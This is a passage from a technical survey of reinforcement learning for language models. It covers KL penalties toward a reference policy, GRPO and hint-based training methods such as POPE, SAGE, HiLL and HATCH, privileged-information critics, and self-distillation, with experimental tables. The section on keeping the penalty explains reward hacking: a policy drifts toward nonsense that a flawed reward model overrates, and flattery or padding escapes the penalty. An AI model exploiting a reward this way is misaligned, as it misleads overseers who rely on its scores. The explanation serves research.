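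They interpret the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, what the designer would expect of a good model before seeing any rewards. The factor exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy combines the two. In the hard-question example, the prior odds of a correct answer are 1 to 99, and the reward multiplies those odds by e at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target from the method used to reach it, which is close to the distinction between a goal and a hint. The reference policy in the penalty helps define the target, while a starting policy only helps the search. Developers often use the same clone for both, so its two roles are easy to overlook.

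The argument is persuasive where variety is valuable, as in conversation or fiction. It is weaker for a maths problem with one right answer, although Korbak and colleagues reply that a model which keeps a spread of answers can show how uncertain it is. The argument also requires a prior that the designer endorses, and no designer would endorse a clone of the faulty lock record. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on practical settings, which would include β.

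A stronger reason to keep the penalty is that the reward may be wrong. Language models, like the Atari agents, often train on a reward model learned from comparisons, and it makes mistakes. Suppose good answers have a true and predicted reward of 1, and bad answers 0. The reward model also scores one kind of nonsense at 2, though its true reward is 0. The reference gives a good answer half the time and the nonsense once in a million attempts. The table shows the optimal policy for each β.

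| β | Good answers (= true reward) | Nonsense | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | almost 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 |

A moderate penalty gives the best true result because nonsense is rare in the reference. However, the penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is. If the reference produced the overrated nonsense once in 100 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 would produce it about 75 percent of the time. The penalty could therefore fail to prevent flattery or padding that is already common in the demonstrations.

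Tiapkin and colleagues give theoretical support for the protection. In their analysis, the agent infers a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of the clone's attempts. Staying near the clone keeps the agent to the kinds of behaviour that people have judged, where the inferred reward is most reliable. With enough comparisons and demonstrations, the bound on how many attempts the agent needs is of the same order as when it observes the true reward. But they show that if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, that many demonstrations would make the clone nearly as good by itself.

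The practical evidence is less favourable to the penalty itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier comparison between an explicit penalty and early stopping, in which the developer halts training when the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. At the same KL distance, the penalty gained more proxy reward but no more true reward. So the benefit may come from staying near the reference, by whatever means. Early stopping leaves the objective as pure reward, but it works only because the developer doesn't let the agent finish maximising it. The developer still uses closeness to the reference to decide which policies are acceptable.

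### Keeping, weakening or dropping the penalty

Recent work on language models still treats the penalty as standard, and usually applies it to departures from a reference model just trained on example responses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) defines the objective of the later reinforcement learning this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives errors in the reward model as the reason for the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for research on catalysts, adds that the penalty keeps the model's language from deteriorating and its answers in the required format. If the reward doesn't measure clear language or correct format, the designer has specified them only through the examples.

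The same β can have quite different effects in these systems. The textbook's version sums the penalty over every token (a word or piece of a word) and usually gives the reward once, at the end. *CatalyticMLLM* instead averages the penalty over the length of the answer. If a model departs from the reference by 0.01 per token, the total is 1 for a 100-token answer and 100 for a 10,000-token answer, but the average is 0.01 for both. At β = 0.1, the summed penalty on the longer answer is 10, which would far outweigh a reward of 1.

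*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. This is probably because a program can often check a mathematical answer against a known solution, so the reward needs less protection and the penalty mostly discourages useful departures. Without the penalty, the example responses affect only the starting policy, so they are a hint.

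Annealing β to zero gives the same final objective as omitting the penalty, but the penalty helps the agent during training. As β falls, the optimal policy moves towards the highest-reward actions, and where several earn the same reward, it keeps the reference's proportions among them. While β is above zero, a varied reference also keeps the agent trying alternatives, which an annealed proxy reward may fail to do. For this reason, Baker and colleagues used their penalty in place of the usual bonus for random behaviour. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, it explores as a person might instead of pressing keys at random.

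However, annealing also removes the protection against a flawed reward, and may do so quite suddenly. In the example with the overrated nonsense, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the optimal policy's share of good answers from 96 percent to 0.1 percent. A developer watching only the predicted reward would see it nearly double.

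## Hints in the prompt when training language models

Example solutions can also help a language model during reinforcement learning itself. A developer puts part of a solution, or advice drawn from it, in the prompt while the model attempts the question. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the developer removes the hint after training. Several research groups have proposed such methods since 2025, mostly for mathematics problems, to fix a weakness in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

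### How GRPO stalls

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. If rollout i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of reward in the group).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

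For a model that succeeds with probability p on each of G rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

as Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, point out. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.1 percent, only about 0.8 percent of groups are mixed. A hint that raises the success rate to 30 percent makes about 94 percent of them mixed. A hint can also help too much, because at a success rate of 99 percent the figure falls back to 8 percent. The best success rate for learning is one half.

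How often GRPO stalls depends on the model and the questions. Liao and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, failed to solve 40 percent of its training questions even once during training. For Alibaba's stronger Qwen3-4B, the figure was 1.3 percent.

More random exploration does not seem to help. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tried rewarding the model for less predictable word choices and loosening GRPO's limits on how far one update can move the model. Neither change helped the model solve more hard problems, and both made its output increasingly random. Rewarding the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts did worse than ordinary GRPO, since that reward still depends on a first success.

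Adding easier problems did not help either. In a small test, a model trained on one hard problem and one unrelated easy problem learned the hard one more slowly than when trained on the hard one alone. It kept improving on the easy problem, where it already earned reward, and those updates interfered with its progress on the hard one.

### Showing a solution or training on it

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution:

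1. Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts.
2. For each problem they tried beginnings of several lengths, and kept the shortest from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. They trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of original problems and problems with the partial solution attached, along with an instruction to study it and continue from there.

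GRPO trains the model only on its own continuation, so the model is not trained to reproduce the human text. The method resembles starting a game from a recorded state, except that the model reads the earlier steps instead of taking them.

For comparison, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model to reproduce the full human solutions and another to reproduce the partial solutions followed by successful endings that the model had written itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without hints. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school students.

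| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on partial solutions and the model's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

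GRPO made considerable progress without hints, even on problems chosen because the model had failed them 128 times. POPE helped mainly by widening the range of problems the model could sometimes solve. It added about 10 points when the model had 16 attempts, but only 2 when it had one.

The hints mattered more for the hard problems when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy ones. Success on the hard problems fell to 2.2 percent without hints but was 14.0 percent with them. On AIME, both versions scored about 62 percent, well above either run on hard problems alone. Almost all of that improvement came from the easy problems. The hints added only 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT.

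Both fine-tuned models did worse on AIME than the untrained model. Qu and colleagues found that long fine-tuning made the model memorise the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in its own style or the human one. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning solved almost no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. This is good evidence that human solutions can be useful to read but bad to imitate, at least for this model. It doesn't show whether a model would also learn badly from solutions in a style closer to its own.

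LUFFY, an earlier method, uses outside solutions from another model. It replaces one rollout in each group with a correct solution, typically from DeepSeek-R1, so every group contains at least one success. (Another approach is to train the model to match a copy of itself that has read the solution.)

Under GRPO's formula, LUFFY amounts to imitation where the model fails. If the model's seven attempts are all wrong, the outside solution has an advantage of 2.65, and training pushes the model towards that text. If four of the seven are right, the advantage falls to 0.77, and if all seven are right, it is 0. Imitation therefore weakens as the model improves, but stays at its strongest on questions the model never solves.

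Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably with human solutions on their hard problems. Its results in other studies vary widely.

### Plans and advice instead of partial solutions

A hint can be a short plan instead of text from the solution. In SAGE, Liao and colleagues' self-hinting method, the model reads a reference solution and writes itself such a plan. It then attempts the question with the plan, but not the solution, in its prompt. SAGE first tries each question with no hint. If every attempt fails, it tries again with a more informative plan, up to three levels, until at least one attempt succeeds. The hints change the distribution of the model's attempts but not the reward for a correct answer.

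The most useful success rate is one half, so the right hint depends on how good the model currently is. SAGE therefore has the model write new plans throughout training. On a set of 4,500 very hard questions, this gave accuracy 2.0 points higher than preparing ten different plans per question before training. Preparing ten plans was 0.9 points better than preparing one.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, also avoid partial solutions. When all the model's attempts fail, their method, HINT, gives it general advice about strategy and leaves it to work out the steps. HINT also gives less weight to groups whose updates look unstable.

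The table shows average accuracy without hints on each study's mathematics benchmarks, six for SAGE and four for HINT. The last column gives results for SAGE in the Liao and colleagues row and for HINT in the Wang and colleagues row.

| Study | Model | Untrained | GRPO | LUFFY | Plans or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 23.9 |
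| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.4 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.1 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 |

LUFFY beat GRPO in four of the six comparisons and did worse than no training in the other two. Liao and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the smaller models' own. The better results in the other study fit this explanation, because Wang and colleagues used the shortest of several correct solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was probably easier for small models to imitate. But the two studies also used different questions and models, so this explanation is only plausible.

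HINT's headline gain of 14.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B is measured against the untrained model. Its gain over GRPO, which scored 39.9, is 3.0 points. Most of that smaller gain came from the advice, since ordinary GRPO with the same advice scored 42.1. Wang and colleagues also tested BREAD, which looks for a partial solution just long enough that some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. It also scored 39.9. HINT helped most on hard questions, raising accuracy on the most difficult level of the MATH-500 benchmark from 58.2 to 66.4 percent.

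SAGE's gains over GRPO are smaller, between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and required more computation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train for the same number of steps. A faster version that chose the hint level from the previous pass through the data took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored 41.9. Liao and colleagues also used the benchmark scores themselves to choose which checkpoint to report from each run, so differences of about a point are less certain.

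Hints from a stronger model were not always more useful. Liao and colleagues tested Scaf-GRPO, which used hints from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2, and it scored slightly below GRPO on all three models. The researchers suspect the hints revealed too much.

### The same reward but a different objective

All these methods leave the reward function alone, but most of them change what training maximises. The developer wants a model that succeeds without hints:

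J = average over questions x of E[ R ], when the model answers x.

While a hint h is in the prompt, training instead maximises

J_hint = average over questions x of E[ R ], when the model answers x with h attached.

A policy can do very well on J_hint and badly on J. Suppose every prompt shows the first five choices of the ten-choice lock. A policy can copy them and learn the last five, so it opens the lock every time and J_hint is 1. Without the hint, it has to guess the first five and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so J is about 0.001.

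The hint was still useful, because the untrained policy would succeed only once in a million attempts. If the developer now includes prompts without the hint, about one in 128 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and GRPO can start to reinforce the correct first half. POPE therefore mixes hinted and unhinted problems equally, so that the model learns both to reach a promising position and to finish from it.

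For the lock, this assumes that the policy can enter the last five choices correctly whether it read the first five or entered them itself. A language model may not transfer what it has learned as reliably. Qu and colleagues suggest that transfer happens because reasoning models often restate and recheck earlier steps, so attempts with a hint include reasoning that the model could also have produced without it.

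One POPE experiment changed the instruction so that the model had to continue the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. This model solved more problems with hints than the ordinary POPE model, but did worse without them. So the wording of a training prompt can affect how well the model does without hints, and higher reward on hinted questions is not reliable evidence of progress on the same questions without hints. The main comparison between POPE and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of mixing hinted and unhinted problems, because both methods trained on unhinted ones.

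Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a model with partial solutions. Its training reward rose quickly while its accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed.

*Teach to Learn* (2026), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent, compared the updates from hinted and unhinted attempts in experiments on Qwen3-8B. The two kinds of updates often pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so a small step that improves one kind of attempt would do little for the other. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because noisy estimates of updates in a model with billions of parameters tend to be nearly perpendicular even when the true directions are partly aligned.

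Their second experiment is more convincing. They gave the model several hints for each failed question instead of one, so that hinted attempts made up more of the training. Accuracy measured without hints rose faster at first, then declined. With a single hint per question, it rose more slowly but kept improving.

### Rewarding hints that transfer

A developer can try to choose hints whose benefits will last. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to do this. Their method, HiLL, works as follows when all of the main model's attempts at a question fail:

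1. The hint-writer reads the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
2. The method rejects hints that reveal the answer or an important calculation.
3. The main model makes eight attempts with each remaining hint.
4. HiLL scores each hint, and the main model trains on the attempts made with the best one.
5. The hint-writer trains with GRPO on the scores of its four hints.

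The score is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by exp(−ρ/T), where T is a constant and ρ measures how much the correct answers rely on the hint. For one answer, this reliance is

ln π(answer | question and hint) − ln π(answer | question),

and ρ is the average over the correct answers. If an answer is just as likely without the hint, its reliance is 0. Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ),

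where p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it. If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it must already succeed at least 4 percent of the time without one.

This result applies to the model before the update, so it doesn't show how much the update will help. It also means that a very helpful hint must have high reliance, so the two parts of the score conflict. For example, if a hint raises success from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, ρ is at least ln 300, or about 5.7.

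In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the answer, which makes the score less closely tied to the proof. At their setting of T = 0.3, a reliance of 0.1 per token reduces a hint's score by only 28 percent. But over 1,000 tokens the total reliance is 100, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing about success without the hint.

The experiments give better support. Xia and colleagues used the same questions and six benchmarks as Liao and colleagues, whose paper supplied the GRPO and SAGE scores.

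| Model | GRPO | SAGE | HiLL without transfer weighting | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

Without the transfer weighting, training a separate hint-writer worked about as well as self-hinting. The weighting added 0.9 and 1.5 points, and also helped on general science and knowledge tests. Reliance on hints stayed low with the weighting but climbed steadily without it. Each HiLL step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on the Qwen model.

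The weighting also made hints shorter and more general. One problem was to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The weighted hint-writer's 18-word hint was to write the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. With that hint, the main model succeeded 13 percent of the time. The unweighted hint-writer used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations, and the main model succeeded 38 percent of the time.

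Another of the paper's examples shows a weakness in the measure. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25. The weighted hint describes the result as "just above 25", which nearly gives away the answer. A leaked answer might change the probability of only the last few tokens, so the reliance score, averaged over the whole solution, could still be low. This example shows that neither the score nor the filter reliably prevents leaks, though one hint can't show how often they happen.

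### Correcting the probabilities

Choosing better hints makes transfer more likely, but training still optimizes J_hint. One way to train for J instead is to let the model answer with the hint and then update it as if it had seen only the question. Liao and colleagues tried this with SAGE's hints on their very hard questions, and average accuracy fell from 59.2 to 56.5. The model had produced the answers with the hint in its prompt, and training reinforced them for the prompt without it, where they might be extremely unlikely.

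HINT also computes its updates for the unhinted question, but it limits the resulting harm by giving some groups less weight. A group's weight depends on how many of its tokens keep a similar probability between sampling and updating, and on how consistent the changes in probability are. This weighting makes training more stable and raised HINT's average score by 0.7 to 1.6 points over ordinary GRPO with the same advice, but the objective is still not J.

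Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, use a standard statistical correction called importance sampling. They multiply each answer's effect on training by

w = π(answer | question) / π(answer | question and hint).

With importance weighting, an answer that the hint made ten times more likely counts a tenth as much, which offsets its appearing ten times as often. If a hint raises the success rate from p to q, the average weight is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. For a hint that raises the rate from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, the average weight is 1/300 for successes and 1.43 for failures.

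The correction is exact, but it limits how much hints can help. In 1,000 attempts without a hint, the model succeeds once on average, and that success has a weight of 1. With the hint, it succeeds 300 times with an average weight of 1/300, so the total weight is the same. With the exact correction, hints make the learning signal much steadier but no larger on average.

The algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues ran is less strict, because it weights each token separately instead of the whole answer. Suppose a hint doubles the probability of ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer and leaves the rest unchanged. The exact correction gives the whole answer a weight of 1/1,024, while the algorithm gives those ten tokens half weight and the other 990 full weight. Successes with hints therefore have much more influence than they would under the exact correction, which is probably one reason the method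 learns at a useful rate. The proof covers only whole-answer weights, so it doesn't show that the algorithm they ran maximises J.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. Each hint was the shortest opening portion of a reference solution, in steps of 20 percent, that led to at least one success in eight attempts. They also ran their own version of POPE on the same data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt without hints, on three benchmarks and on the training problems. The results for the largest model are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.

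| Qwen2.5 model | Benchmarks: GRPO | POPE | Off-Context GRPO | Training problems: GRPO | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 3B | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Off-Context GRPO had the best benchmark average for every model. But POPE, which doesn't correct the probabilities, solved more of the training problems when given no hints. The gap was largest for the 3B model, where Off-Context GRPO barely improved on GRPO. These results are consistent with the correction giving little weight to hinted successes. If uncorrected training mainly taught models to depend on hints, POPE should have solved fewer of these problems than Off-Context GRPO.

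The benchmark advantage also came mostly from one test, Gaokao2023, which is based on China's university entrance exam. With the 7B model, Off-Context GRPO beat POPE by 2.7 points on that test, about as much as scores varied between runs, and by 0.4 and 1.1 points on the other two tests.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that uncorrected hint methods perform worse than GRPO in smaller models because these models can't handle the mismatch between the objectives. Their figures support this for BREAD and for PrefixRL, which starts the model's answer with part of a solution, although some of the gaps are tiny. But POPE outperformed GRPO at both smaller sizes. The correction may well be useful, but hints can transfer without it.

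### Reducing the weight of hinted attempts

SAGE, HINT and HiLL give a hint only when every unhinted attempt at a question fails, so they use fewer hints as the model improves. But questions that remain too hard still get hinted groups of attempts, and these groups can have as much influence late in training as at the start. HATCH, the hint-annealing method in *Teach to Learn*, directly reduces the weight of these groups.

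At each step, HATCH measures the share of questions with no successful unhinted attempt, n, and the share with mixed results, m. It smooths both over time and multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by

β = κ · ( n / (n + m) )^γ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The constant κ sets the overall weight, and γ sets how sharply it falls. With both equal to 1, β is 0.75 when 60 percent of questions have no success and 20 percent have mixed results, and 0.14 when those shares are 10 and 60 percent. The hints therefore count most when the model has little else to learn from, and no schedule has to be set in advance.

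Unlike the schedule Christiano proposed, this one doesn't have to end at zero. The weight β depends on the relative sizes of n and m, not on how many questions remain unsolved. If the model always solves 90 percent of its questions, always fails 5 percent and has mixed results on 5 percent, β is 0.5, the same as if it always failed half and had mixed results on the other half. J_hint can therefore remain part of the objective until training stops.

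In HATCH, the same model solves questions and writes the hints, and it earns a reward when its hints help. Learning to write hints can interfere with learning to solve problems, so when the two updates conflict, HATCH removes the part of the hint-writing update that directly opposes the solving update. For example, if the solving update is (1, 0) and the hint-writing update is (−1, 1), HATCH changes the hint-writing update to (0, 1).

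Averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks, HATCH beat the best earlier method by 1.02 points on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 2.84 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4.32 on Qwen3-8B. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't measure annealing alone. The Llama gain is also fragile, because that model solves very few competition problems. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 1.11 to 3.33 percent, which is two more correct answers in every 90. On the same tests, HiLL beat GRPO by only 0.35 points with this model, while Xia and colleagues found gains of about 3 points with larger ones. The experiment with several hints per question is therefore stronger evidence for annealing, because heavy use of hints helped early and hurt later.

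## Information available only during training

A strong enough language model could work out any hint in its prompt from the question alone. Other hints depend on facts the agent can't work out this way. For example, a simulator stores what is behind every wall, and a demonstrator may have seen the room before. Researchers call information privileged if it is available during training but not when the agent is in use.

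### Two doors and a map

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors with a map on the wall between them. One door is safe and gives a reward of 1, the other hides a trap and gives −1, and their positions change at random between attempts. Reading the map shows which door is safe but reduces the reward by 0.1. The best policy is to read the map first, which earns 0.9.

A demonstrator who already knows the safe door walks straight through it and earns 1. Half of the recordings therefore go left and half go right. If a clone goes left with probability p, its average loss on these recordings is

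−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. The clone picks a door at random and averages 0. It never learns to read the map, because no demonstrator needed to. More recordings would not help, and the demonstrator made no mistakes that a designer could remove.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one that the imitator learns the imitation gap. They prove that a perfect imitator learns an average of what the teacher does:

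π_imitator(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | the agent observes o ].

Here S is the full state, and the average covers all the states that look the same to the agent.

The gap can also hinder later reinforcement learning. In the Poisoned Doors task, the first door needs a fixed code and earns 1. The other doors need no code, but one of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2 and the rest earn −2. An agent that can't see which door earns 2 should enter the code. The teacher can see it and always opens that door. With four doors, the teacher's imitator picks at random among the last three and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. To do better, it has to stop opening those doors and then find the code by chance, which is no easier than opening the ten-choice lock.

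### When to stop imitating

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher only where the agent's own observations are enough to predict what the teacher will do. Its loss in each state is

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−α · d).

Calculating d requires a second output on the agent's network, trained only to imitate the teacher. The distance d is the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and this output's prediction, and α sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d grows. If the teacher is certain to go left and the output gives left a probability of 50 percent, d is ln 2. With α = 4, imitation then gets a weight of 1/16 and reward gets 15/16. If the prediction matches the teacher exactly, imitation gets all the weight.

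The table compares ADVISOR with other training methods. The first two rows give the expected reward from the best of ten randomly chosen settings, and the remaining rows give success rates in realistic simulated buildings.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Crossing lava, teacher acts randomly near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
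| Walking to a given position | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a type of object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

On Poisoned Doors, only the ADVISOR methods reached the best possible score for an agent without the teacher's information. They probably did so by using reward to learn which door to choose and the teacher to learn how to enter the code, which never changes. In the object search, training with reward alone had a slightly higher success rate by the end, but after a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded 22.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for reward alone.

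Weihs and colleagues also varied how far the teacher and the agent could see in a search for a hidden goal. Agents came close to the best possible result when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but did much worse when it could see even slightly further.

ADVISOR's rule gives imitation less weight when the agent can't predict the teacher. This handles a teacher who acts at random near the goal, but the rule doesn't test whether the agent should copy the teacher. A teacher who always makes the same mistake is easy to predict, so imitation would keep its full weight, and an agent with the faulty lock record would keep copying it.

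The rule could fail in the same way with an expert teacher if the map were in a corridor before the doors. The teacher would always walk past it, the agent could predict this perfectly, and the loss would train the agent to walk past too. When the map is between the doors, the agent can't predict the teacher's choice, so reward gets most of the weight and the agent can learn to read the map.

### A critic that sees more than the agent

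An agent can also benefit from privileged information without imitating anyone. In an actor-critic method, the critic's estimates help train the actor, but only the actor is needed once training ends. An asymmetric actor-critic therefore gives the critic the full state and the actor only what the agent will observe in use.

Information available only during training can make learning less noisy. Suppose a hidden coin toss adds 10 to the reward in half of all attempts, whatever the agent does. A critic without access to the result predicts the average of 5, so each attempt appears 5 better or 5 worse than it should, and the algorithm makes the agent's actions more or less likely because of luck. A critic given the result subtracts the right amount every time, which cuts the coin's contribution to the variance from 25 to 0.

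This use of the critic doesn't change the objective. The actor chooses without seeing the coin, so subtracting an amount b that doesn't depend on the action changes the average update by

b · Σ π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = b · ∇ Σ π(a) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as training adjusts the policy. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the rate of change of their sum is 0.

A critic that receives the state of the environment but not the agent's memory can introduce bias when an algorithm updates after each step, using the critic's estimate for the next state in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. For example, two agents may face the same doors when only one has read a map and remembers it. The critic's input is the same for both agents, so it has to give them the same value.

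Suppose the agent reads the map half the time and, when it does, always picks the safe door. The true value of standing at the doors is 1 if the agent has read the map and 0 if it hasn't, but the critic estimates 0.5 in both cases. Reading the map therefore seems to be worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 and skipping it 0.5, so training makes the agent read the map less often. Skipping it seems better by 0.1, the penalty for reading, however often the agent reads it.

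Baisero and Amato analysed this bias in 2022 and proposed giving the critic both the state and the agent's history of observations and actions. The estimates then become 0.9 for reading the map and 0 for skipping it, and the critic still has the hidden information that reduces noise. A critic that sees only the state is also unbiased if the state includes everything the agent's choices depend on, as it does when the agent has no memory and acts only on what is currently in view. The bias is most likely to matter in tasks where an agent must gather and remember information.

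### Learning to follow advice, then to do without it

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, give the agent advice as an extra input. A single piece of advice might be a direction, a point to head for, or a subgoal such as opening the blue door. Training has two stages:

1. The agent learns to follow advice on simple tasks, with a reward that pays for following it correctly as well as for finishing the task.
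2. A coach guides this agent through a new, harder task. Behaviour cloning then trains a second policy on the resulting attempts, with the advice removed from the input.

A reward for following advice would normally make following it part of the goal, but here only the first policy receives that reward. The second policy learns from what the first one did. In the trials with human coaches, the researchers cloned only successful attempts, so bad advice that led to failure had no direct effect on the second policy.

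In a simulated maze of 13 by 13 cells, the final policy reached its target 45 percent of the time with the best kind of advice, compared with 28 percent for cloning an expert and 8 percent for reinforcement learning. Across the four test mazes of this type, the method needed about an eighth as many pieces of supervision as cloning an expert and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning, even counting the first stage. These ratios count one click by a coach, one demonstrated action and one reward equally. In small trials with real people, half an hour of coaching taught a simulated four-legged robot about as much as thousands of additional scripted rewards.

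The final policy is limited by how well the first one interprets advice. On two of the robot's mazes, reinforcement learning had no success within the normal budget but became almost perfect after a million rewards, while the coached policy stopped improving earlier. Watkins and colleagues also assume that the agent can work out the right action from its observations. Advice to take the left door because the right one has a trap the agent can't see would violate this assumption. Without that advice in its input, the second policy would have to guess, as the clone does.

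### A model that teaches itself

When a checker rewards a language model for completing a partial solution, the reward still determines which answers training reinforces. Distillation instead trains one model to reproduce another's predictions. In self-distillation, the other model is a copy of the first that is given extra information, such as a worked example or an error message.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model answers a question x, and the environment returns feedback f, such as a failed test. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f can include that answer too. The copy then reads the question and the feedback and gives its own probabilities for each token of the original answer y. Training minimises

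L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, f, y so far) ),

summed over the tokens of y, with the copy held fixed during each update. A token gains probability if the copy rates it higher than the model does, by an amount that depends on

ln( π(token | x, f, y so far) / π(token | x, y so far) ).

If the model gave a faulty token a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.1, the token's credit is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. If the model gave a better token 0.2 and the copy gives it 0.8, its credit is about +1.4. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same credit.

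On recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, SDPO raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-8B to 48.8 percent, while GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. On science and tool-use questions, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. However, SDPO scored lower in three of the ten comparisons that make up those averages, and about 70 percent of its total advantage came from one model on chemistry.

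The copy can help with a problem even if it can't solve it. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts, and trained on each one separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Before training, the copy's accuracy was below 1 percent on almost all of these problems and exactly zero on 78 percent of them.

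*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loss but gives the copy an expert demonstration instead of feedback. Its method, SDFT, uses no reward from the environment. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42 percent of examples without a demonstration and all of them with one, so it had much to learn from the copy.

A model trained with SDFT on facts about recent natural disasters answered 98 percent of indirect questions correctly, compared with 80 percent for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on written answers. SDFT also preserved the model's way of reasoning. When the demonstrations for medical questions contained no reasoning, fine-tuning lowered a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, while SDFT raised it to 43.7 percent.

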